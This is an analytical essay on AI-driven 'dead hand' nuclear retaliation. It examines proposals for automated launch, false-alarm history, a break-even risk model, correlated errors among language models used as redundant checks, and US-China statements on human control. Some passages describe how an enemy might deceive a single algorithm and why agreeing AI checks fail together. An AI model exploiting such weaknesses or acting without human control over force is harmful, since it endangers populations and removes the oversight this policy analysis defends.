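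He admitted that people would also struggle in those conditions, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better. He argued that a system that reacts strongly to missing or odd data might launch by mistake, but one designed to discount such data would be slower to recognise a real attack. It would then have little advantage over the people it was supposed to replace.

Horowitz raised a related difficulty. Algorithms usually learn from large numbers of examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. A warning system would have to learn from simulations.

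The 2024 article answers this objection better than it answers O'Brien's. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the current warning system already collects abundant data that could train algorithms for separate, limited tasks. This is convincing for recognising the heat of a rocket. American satellites routinely detected the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, as Tracy and Wright mention, so some of the examples even come from a war. But a system that authorises retaliation would also have to tell an attack from a test, a space launch or a deliberate deception, and work out who was responsible. More launch data would not show what a nuclear attack looks like when half the sensors are gone.

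Under the proposal, a person would step in whenever the algorithms disagree about ambiguous data. This rule is sensible, but it undermines the case for an automatic mode. The algorithms are most likely to disagree in a confused attack with damaged sensors, which is when people are expected to be too slow or dead. An enemy might even prevent retaliation by deceiving just one algorithm. The designers could let the system launch on a majority vote instead, but then it would need less evidence to launch. AI does not remove the old conflict between always retaliating when attacked and never launching by mistake.

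It is also doubtful that the machine would save much time. It can't slow incoming missiles or make satellites detect a launch before it happens. Sending the order and firing the land-based missiles already takes only about three minutes. The remaining time is spent by officers assessing the warning and the president deciding what to do. Manual mode could shorten the assessment, which might be useful. Automatic mode saves the rest of the time by removing the president's decision, which also removes any chance for him or an adviser to question an implausible warning, such as one showing Russia attacking with only four missiles when there is no crisis. The article describes no procedure for calling off a launch that the system has authorised.

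Lowther and McGiffin spent more of the 2024 article on a different worry, that the system might become something like Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. They said they wanted a collection of limited tools and opposed using a general AI. This answers some of the mockery they had received but not O'Brien's objections, since a limited program can also misread a damaged radar.

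Lowther and McGiffin had some reason to complain about the tone of the debate. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, also wanted something more informed than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". The 2024 article quotes them in favour of a serious technical debate. But in the quoted sentence they also criticise vague calls for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", a phrase from Lowther and McGiffin's first essay.

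### What did officials make of it?

The first official response came within weeks from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. He had read the essay, and his immediate answer to whether America needed a dead hand was "No. We do not." He called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature.

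Shanahan's centre had no part in modernising the nuclear command system, so he was not announcing a decision about it. His answer matters mainly because he was keen on AI almost everywhere else and uncomfortable with formal arms control for the technology, so he had no obvious reason to reject the proposal unless he thought it was dangerous.

No American government body is publicly known to have adopted the idea since. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress's defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, an unnamed senior defence official said that the department's policy was still to keep a human in the loop for all decisions on using nuclear weapons. The official added that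 there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

These statements rule out the automatic mode but leave room for much of the manual one, in which AI speeds up the warning and suggests a response while the president still gives the order. In 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But he also quoted General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, who had told a Senate subcommittee in March that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority.

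## Would automatic retaliation prevent more wars than it might start?

Automatic retaliation could prevent a war by convincing an enemy that killing the leadership would not stop retaliation. It could also start one by launching in response to an attack that never happened. Nobody has measured either effect, so any comparison rests partly on guesses. A small model can show which guesses matter most and how rare false launches would have to be for the system to prevent more wars than it starts.

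### When a surer reply deters

The threat of retaliation deters a rational attacker when the chance of retaliation (r) multiplied by the harm it would do to the attacker (C) is greater than the gain from striking (G).

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that striking would benefit the attacker by 5 and retaliation would harm it by 100. Deterrence then holds as long as the attacker puts the chance of retaliation above 5%. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the attacker already had no reason to strike. But if the attacker thinks a decapitation strike would cut the chance of retaliation to 3%, a machine that raises it to 50% turns a small expected gain into a large expected loss.

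Because nuclear retaliation is so destructive, r has to be very low before automation helps. That is unlikely for a country with missile submarines at sea and several ways of reaching them, but possible for one whose launch orders all pass through a single vulnerable place. Automation makes up only for the loss of leaders and communications, since a machine can't fire missiles that the attack has destroyed.

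Deterrence also depends on the attacker's own estimate of r. A machine that the attacker doesn't know about, or doesn't believe in, adds nothing to deterrence but can still launch by mistake. The Soviet Union accepted that risk without the added deterrence when it kept Perimeter secret.

There is some evidence that people find automated threats more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments in Britain about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that he had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, and others read that an AI system would launch it automatically. In the first study, of 800 members of the public, those who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage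 points higher, on average, than those who read the ordinary one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

Participants in that study were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this wording in two later studies, one of about 1,060 members of the public and one of 117 members of Parliament. All three studies found at least some support for the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

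The results probably overstate the benefit of a dead hand. Participants judged a threat to start a nuclear war over an invasion, which is much harder to believe from a human leader than a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real adversary might have no such confirmation.

The simple inequality leaves out the fear of being attacked. In a crisis, a government weighs striking against the danger of being struck, so the harm it hopes to avoid by striking counts towards G. An enemy that thinks the machine might launch by mistake has another reason to strike first if it has any hope of disabling the machine, so automation could raise G as well as r. In the British studies, members of the public thought an accidental launch was more likely when the threat was automated, but members of Parliament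 did not.

### How often could the machine be wrong?

The added yearly risk of a mistaken war is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of the year the machine is armed, the number of false alarms in a year, and the extra chance that a false alarm passes every check and causes a launch. Only the extra chance counts because people might also launch on a false alarm if the decision were theirs. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a much more detailed model of this kind for the United States and Russia. It uses fault trees, which set out the combinations of failures that could lead to war, and treats false alarms as random events with an average rate.

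If, to use purely illustrative numbers, automation cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 0.10% to 0.08%, it would prevent one attack every 5,000 years on average. If leaders armed the machine for two weeks a year and serious false alarms occurred twice a year, the armed machine would face one about every 13 years. To break even, automation could add no more than one war every 5,000 years, so the machine could wrongly launch on at most about 1 in 385 of those alarms, beyond any wrongful launches people would have ordered.

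The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Illustrative case | Most wrong launches the machine could make and still break even |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 385 false alarms |
| The machine is armed all year, with the same benefit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation cuts the yearly chance of attack only to 0.098% | 1 in 3,850 |
| False alarms are ten times as frequent while the machine is armed | 1 in 3,850 |
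| The benefit is a tenth as large and false alarms are ten times as frequent | 1 in 38,500 |
| Automation prevents no attacks | None |

A machine that is right 384 times out of 385 doesn't sound very hard to build, but the example favors the machine by assuming that at least a fifth of the year's danger of attack falls within the two weeks when it is armed. If the danger were spread evenly over the year, those two weeks would contain less than 4% of it, and the machine could not prevent a fifth of all attacks. Crises do concentrate danger like this, but they probably concentrate false alarms too, since both sides' forces are busier and more of what they do looks threatening. An enemy who knows that the machine is usually off could also strike before anyone turns it on.

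The calculation also assumes that a mistaken launch would do as much harm as a prevented attack would have done. A mistaken launch at another nuclear power would probably provoke retaliation and kill people in both countries, whereas a decapitation strike that prevented retaliation would destroy only one. When an automated system fails to deter an attack, it also increases the death toll by spreading the war to the attacker's cities. A government that cares about total deaths should therefore demand an error rate below the break-even point.

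Two false alarms a year is a guess, but one with some evidence behind it. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) points out that there is little public information on how often American officers have held emergency conferences about possible attacks. The second-highest level, the Threat Assessment Conference, can include the country's most senior officer. Only the highest, the Missile Attack Conference, brings in the president. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig's website, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference before 1980, but officers held at least three Threat Assessment Conferences between October 1979 and March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes one that followed real Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands. The launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible impact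 area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

How long a retaliation system stays armed depends partly on what the other side does. *False alarms, true dangers?* (Barrett, 2016) advises the United States to do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate its dead hand, and to consider avoiding new electromagnetic pulse weapons that might look like an attack on Russian command links. This advice is sensible if the accident model is roughly right, because halving the time armed would then halve the risk, however good or bad the software is.

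No government could prove from experience that its machine met even the easier standard. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 385, the designers would need to see it handle about 1,150 false alarms without a mistake. At two false alarms a year, that would take nearly 580 years. They could run simulations instead, but simulations test only the faults that somebody thought to include. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet designers set a far stricter target for their command system. An unauthorised launch was to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could never have tested whether the system met that target.

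### Waiting for explosions

The result is very different if the machine waits until its sensors register nuclear explosions. A false satellite alarm then cannot cause a launch by itself, because the sensors must also register explosions at home while the lines to the leadership are dead. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this combination occurs without an attack once in 100 years. With the other numbers as in the first example, the machine would start as many wars as it prevented if it launched wrongly in about half of those cases.

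Under the accident model, a system like Perimeter therefore fares much better than the American proposal, which would respond to weapons still in flight. Waiting weakens deterrence somewhat, because the attack destroys missiles on the ground, but perhaps not by much. Podvig cites a Soviet document which suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and that these alone could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Even this smaller C would outweigh almost any gain.

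Waiting might even lower the total risk of a mistaken launch. If the machine restrained leaders as Yarynich claimed Perimeter did, some false alarms that would have led them to launch would no longer do so. This is the best safety argument for a dead hand, but it applies only if leaders change their behaviour. The 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's nuclear doctrine list reliable data on a missile launch as a condition that could allow nuclear use. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing, but he writes that a real move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

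Real explosions can also trigger mistaken retaliation if an accident, a single unauthorised launch or an attack by a third country destroys the capital. Podvig, citing an interview with Gennady Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for one missile or even one nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Designers could require a minimum number of explosions before the system retaliates. A high minimum would prevent some mistaken wars, but if it leaked, an attacker would learn how large a decapitation strike could be without triggering retaliation.

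### Are several algorithms safer than one?

Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design relies on a different safeguard, requiring several algorithms to agree before the system acts. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes 1 in 1,000 false alarms for a real attack. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one in a billion false alarms.

Suppose that all three algorithms fail together once in 10,000 false alarms because of a shared problem, such as a corrupted data feed or a kind of rocket missing from their training data. Joint failure would then be about 100,000 times as frequent as in the first calculation. Adding more algorithms with the same weakness would hardly help.

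A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be low enough for the first example, though it would leave no margin for a machine armed all year. Requiring the algorithms to agree may therefore be worthwhile. But the safety of the system depends almost entirely on how often all the algorithms fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

Research on language models gives some idea of how far from independent errors can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

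Kohli converts the overlap in errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the standard formula, nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models would never raise that number above about 2.6. People also share errors, but to a lesser degree. Across three tests, the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, and the models to between 2.2 and 2.5.

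Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors. In one collection of tests, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models and found that, on open-ended tasks such as mathematics and coding, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs suggested. When the same science questions were multiple choice, there were almost none that every model got wrong. With 67 models choosing from a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. A warning system also chooses from a short list of answers, but three algorithms would have much less of this protection.

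Specialised programs that read infrared or radar signals might well share fewer faults than language models do, because separate teams could build them on quite different principles. But they would still depend on the same satellites and radars, and probably on the same recordings and simulations. Schwartz and Horowitz mention VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Three different programs given the same data would probably have agreed with each other.

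Requiring unanimity also makes retaliation less certain. If each of three algorithms detects a real attack 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three detect it only about 86% of the time. Designers want independent errors so that the algorithms are less likely to all raise the same false alarm, but that independence also makes it more likely that at least one will miss a real attack.

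### False alarms and a mistaken alert order

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack, which was running as a test on the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command. The software's output reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how. The usual explanation is that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake.

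*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on an explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers noticed contradictions within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches matching those on the display, and the radars had picked up no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes, a Threat Assessment Conference correctly judged the attack to be false. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. Brown praised a design that allowed human judgement to "override computer mistakes". This praise is fair, but the officers could override the computer only because they had evidence that had not passed through it. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon used such evidence to spot the contradictions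 even though their own screens showed the same false attack.

The Soviet Union had made almost the same mistake. In January 1978, according to Podvig, a senior party official visited a warning radar in the Far East. The commander demonstrated the system with training data without telling his superiors, and an alarm of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. The warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system mistook the path of an American missile, used for calibration, for a real one.

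The most famous false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The Arms Control Association repeats the usual version, in which the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Many retellings add that he prevented a nuclear war.

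Podvig corrects much of this story. A computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and the alarm apparently reached the General Staff. Petrov's part was to report that he believed it was false. A check had found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellites did not show the launches. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve many more missiles, and that the system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. A commission later reportedly found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

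Podvig writes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that there were at least three layers of command above Petrov, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. Even if none had, he thinks the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command and then waited for explosions. Podvig adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

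Podvig's correction is useful, but his confidence rests on his view that the Soviet Union would never have launched on a warning alone. General Korobushin said the Soviet missile forces had prepared to do that. If Korobushin was right, Petrov's report mattered more than Podvig allows. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack.

The story of the Norwegian rocket needs similar caution. On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian warning radar detected it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin and two others, who followed the rocket for about eight minutes and came perhaps within two minutes of a deadline. Yeltsin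 announced the next day that he had used his briefcase.

Podvig doubts that anybody activated the briefcases that day. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The alarm itself seems to have been real. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much bigger than earlier ones from the same site. No account suggests that the leadership issued a preliminary command.

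The mistaken preliminary command that Yarynich described was also less serious than it sounds. Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term differently, to mean an order to go on combat alert. That order did not make a launch possible. In the mid-1970s a technical fault automatically generated the order and sent it to about 30 missile force command centres, and only one obeyed.

### How reliable are people?

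These cases support using independent sensors at least as strongly as they support relying on human judgement. A Perimeter-style machine would not have launched in response to any of these alarms, because no bombs had gone off. Even a machine designed to launch when it detected incoming missiles could have avoided a mistaken launch in November 1979 if it had checked the satellites and radars, and in September 1983 if it had needed radars to confirm the satellite warning. But if it had relied on NORAD's processed display in 1979, it would have received a false report of an attack by hundreds of missiles.

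Human judgement had a clearer advantage where the data needed some context. Petrov knew that a few missiles made no sense as a first strike, and the Soviet officers who received the alert order knew something about the world outside their command posts. In the Norwegian case, the rocket was real, so satellites and radars could both have reported it correctly, and someone or something still had to realise that it was not an attack. A programmer could write a rule for each of these situations afterwards, but a person has some chance of coping with one they have not seen before.

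The record is far too small to estimate that chance. If people had correctly handled ten serious and independent alarms out of ten, their failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. Even 100 correct responses out of 100 would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, which is far higher than the 1 in 385 in the example. Experience therefore cannot show that people meet the standard required of machines in the model.

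The publicly known cases are also not a representative sample. A false alarm that led to a nuclear war would probably have left nobody to record it. Many less dramatic alarms are missing too, and Podvig notes that some reached the General Staff fairly regularly. He describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, with almost no documents. The record does show that false alarms recur, that they have varied causes, and that people do not always follow a procedure when they think it has gone wrong.

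Most of the known alarms also came at times when a nuclear attack seemed unlikely. Podvig believes that operators could dismiss them partly because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and partly because they knew their equipment was bad. But leaders would switch on an automatic mode during just such a crisis, when an attack would seem more plausible, and operators with better equipment would have less reason to distrust it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that officers in 1979 and 1980 might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

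Supporters of automation can cite a false alarm from the Carter administration as a reason to distrust people. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, the former CIA director Robert Gates writes that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. The reported number of missiles rose from about 250 to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. He had not woken his wife, because he assumed everyone would soon be dead. The date of the call is disputed, but if the story is broadly right, a capable official believed a false report of an attack and had made up his mind to retaliate before it was corrected.

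People can also hesitate. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, writes that the duty officer should have started a call with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's most senior general. The officers considered it but did not do so at once. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes Odom, who was on the line, as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The delay did no harm because the alarm was false, but in a real attack it would have used up most of the warning time.

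The Soviet alert order is perhaps the most worrying case for anyone who relies on people to prevent a mistaken launch. About 29 of the 30 command centres responded correctly, but one division obeyed, and if the message had been a working launch order, that might have been enough to start a war. The need for a preliminary command from the leadership protected against this, since the other centres' good judgement could not have stopped that division.

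A machine does not panic or despair, and it would apply the same rules at any hour. AI might also make warning more accurate, which would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But a government can have most of these advantages while still requiring a person to approve the launch. The choice is therefore between a machine alone and a machine with a person who can stop it. If people's mistakes were independent of the machine's, and people stopped nine out of ten wrong launches, they would cut the risk of a wrong launch to a tenth of what it would be with the machine alone.

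How well a human officer guards against a mistaken launch depends on whether the officer makes a separate judgement. The officer Podvig imagines, who acts on a red light, does not. In the model, an officer who always obeys the light has the same failure rate as the light, so removing that officer adds no risk. An officer who has other evidence and is allowed to doubt the light can prevent a mistaken war without being able to start one. But the same officer might refuse or hesitate after a real attack, and an enemy planning a decapitation strike would be counting on that.

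## What have the United States and China agreed about human control?

The United States and China declared in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the declaration at a meeting there. Under Donald Trump, the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the American treasury secretary has described a wider understanding about military AI. But the Lima statement is one sentence long and doesn't settle whether a president could approve a nuclear response in peacetime and leave a machine to carry it out.

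### One sentence, published separately

The two governments issued separate summaries of the Lima meeting instead of a joint document. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed that there was a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the main Chinese summary, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same wording for this statement except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed". A spokesperson's account that the ministry published a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), also uses "affirmed".

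The three texts differ more in what surrounds the sentence:

| | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in the nuclear sentence | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Need to deal with the risks of AI systems | Included | Left out | Included |
| Need for care in developing military AI | Included | Left out | Included |

The main Chinese readout had gaps, but the Chinese spokesperson filled them the same day and listed the whole passage among the "common understandings" reached in Lima. China therefore can't easily claim that the sentence was only Biden's view.

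The sentence about human control doesn't mention AI, although the sentences around it do. The contrast between humans and AI came from news reports, such as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Read literally, the sentence applies to any machine, including a trigger with a few fixed rules like the one Soviet engineers designed in the 1980s. This makes it stronger, because a government could not get around it by arguing that its software was too simple to count as AI.

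The statement is weak in other respects. It is not a treaty, and nobody signed it. It doesn't define its terms or provide for inspections or a way to settle disputes about its meaning. It affirms the need to maintain human control, which is slightly weaker than promising to maintain it. Biden also had only two months left in office. When a reporter asked his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

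### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risks a year earlier, at a summit in Woodside, California. U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, which ended without a joint statement. In their Lima summaries, both governments called the dialogue on AI candid and constructive, and noted that they had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear sentence.

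China seems to have needed some persuading. Human control was already American policy, but according to the public radio station WUTC (2024), China had never made such a statement before. In the White House's transcript of a briefing in Lima, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter recalled that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan did not dispute this description, but said the reporter would have to ask Beijing. When pressed on whether China had changed its position, he said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. He was evidently hinting that China had, although it may have rejected the Seoul document because of something else in it.

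Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

### What do the words cover?

Several words in the sentence commit the two governments to less than they seem to. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government had to change anything. "Human" could mean a president, a general or a lieutenant. "Control" could mean that nothing happens unless a person acts, which specialists call having a human in the loop, or only that a person can stop the machine in time. The countdown that Soviet planners abandoned as too dangerous might meet that looser standard, since the leader could have cancelled it. "Use" presumably means firing the weapons. Software that put forces on alert or sent mobile missiles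 out of their bases would not be using them, even though an adversary might see either step as preparation for an attack.

The sentence almost certainly doesn't cover AI in early warning, because a person would still decide how to respond to what the software detected. A president with six minutes to decide and no other source of information might rely entirely on the software, but would still control the decision in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed.

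The sentence agreed in Lima also permits AI that recommends options. It would allow Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, because the president still gives the order. It does not require such a system to show alternatives to the response it suggests, or to explain why it matched the attack to that response.

The Lima statement is better read as ruling out a nuclear response that a leader approves in advance and a machine triggers, as in Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" more naturally means a decision about the attack at hand than one about a set of imaginary attacks. And if approval in advance were enough, the statement would rule out hardly any machine, since somebody always has to write its rules and put it into service. Lowther and McGiffin hold that such approval leaves the AI no authority to decide, and if they are right, their automatic mode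 is compatible with the statement. A government that wanted such a mode could still defend that reading, because no agreed definition exists to prove it wrong.

A leader might instead turn on the automatic mode for a few hours in a crisis and keep the means to turn it off. This has a much better claim to human control, because the leader would be judging a real situation and could change course. But that control lasts only while the leader is alive and in contact with the system, and a dead hand is meant to work after the leader has been killed or cut off.

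Predelegation satisfies the Lima sentence, because the officer who orders the launch is a human and the sentence doesn't require the decision to belong to a head of state. It also doesn't require the human to have any real choice. Even the American instructions in force until 1968, which left commanders almost nothing to decide, would have satisfied it, as would an officer in a bunker who turns a key whenever a red light comes on.

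### The September 2026 channel

Formal talks on AI seem to have lapsed after Biden left office. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks reportedly planned for September as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. Trump and Xi had discussed AI at a summit in May.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September, Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too.

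The two governments nevertheless announced modest arrangements at the end of the visit. They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that according to the White House both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The name itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about any understanding that only one side has described.

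The arrangements may have little to do with nuclear weapons. The Chinese list does not mention human control over their use. Stan notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. That description could cover a false missile warning caused by faulty software, but officials may have had only cyberattacks in mind.

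According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This might be more useful in a nuclear false alarm. If a Chinese warning centre detected what looked like an American launch, a working line between the two militaries might help clear up the mistake, whether or not AI had caused it.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

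### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave CNBC an account of what they had agreed about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

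This understanding is wider than the Lima statement because it also applies to conventional operations. But it is weaker, because people can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and because Bessent's first version takes for granted that AI will make some military decisions. He did not define "major", and the remarks that Reuters quotes do not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike is surely a major military operation.

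The difference between "control" and "involved" matters most for a system that somebody has switched on beforehand. A president who turned on an automatic mode at the start of a crisis would have been involved in any launch it made, and so would a technician who kept it running. Bessent's words could therefore allow an arrangement that the better reading of the Lima sentence rules out. He may not have chosen them carefully, since he was speaking in a television interview and phrased the agreement in more than one way, but no official text has appeared that would correct them.

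China's account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement Bessent described. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something Trump had accepted. His statement is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September.

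Xinhua published its account the day before Bessent spoke, so it is not a denial of his. Xi's phrase is the stronger of the two because it refers to control. But in Lima both governments published nearly the same sentence, whereas the public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mainly one American official's description. The Reuters story mentions "other safeguards" without listing any. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

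Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and the three presidents issued a declaration on the same day. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its last paragraph repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI or human control.

The declaration was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence. That would have brought in Russia, the only one of the three countries whose retaliation system reportedly has an automatic mode. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps Putin refused. The promised dialogue could still take up the subject, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration gives no date for it. They add that China has long resisted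 formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

### A cheap promise or a first step?

The Lima statement was arguably a promise not to do something that neither country wanted to do. Sullivan came close to admitting this when he said that no handover to AI was imminent. By Schelling's standard, a government commits itself by giving up a choice, and Biden and Xi gave up none. Either country could secretly add an automatic mode, and the other would probably never know, because the difference between that mode and human control might be a setting on a computer inside a mountain.

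Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He presented the statement as a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety, but declined to predict further steps, which he said would depend partly on China. China's resistance to nuclear talks gives this view some weight, since even one agreed sentence about who should make nuclear decisions was new. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, singled out the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely followed the previous year's.

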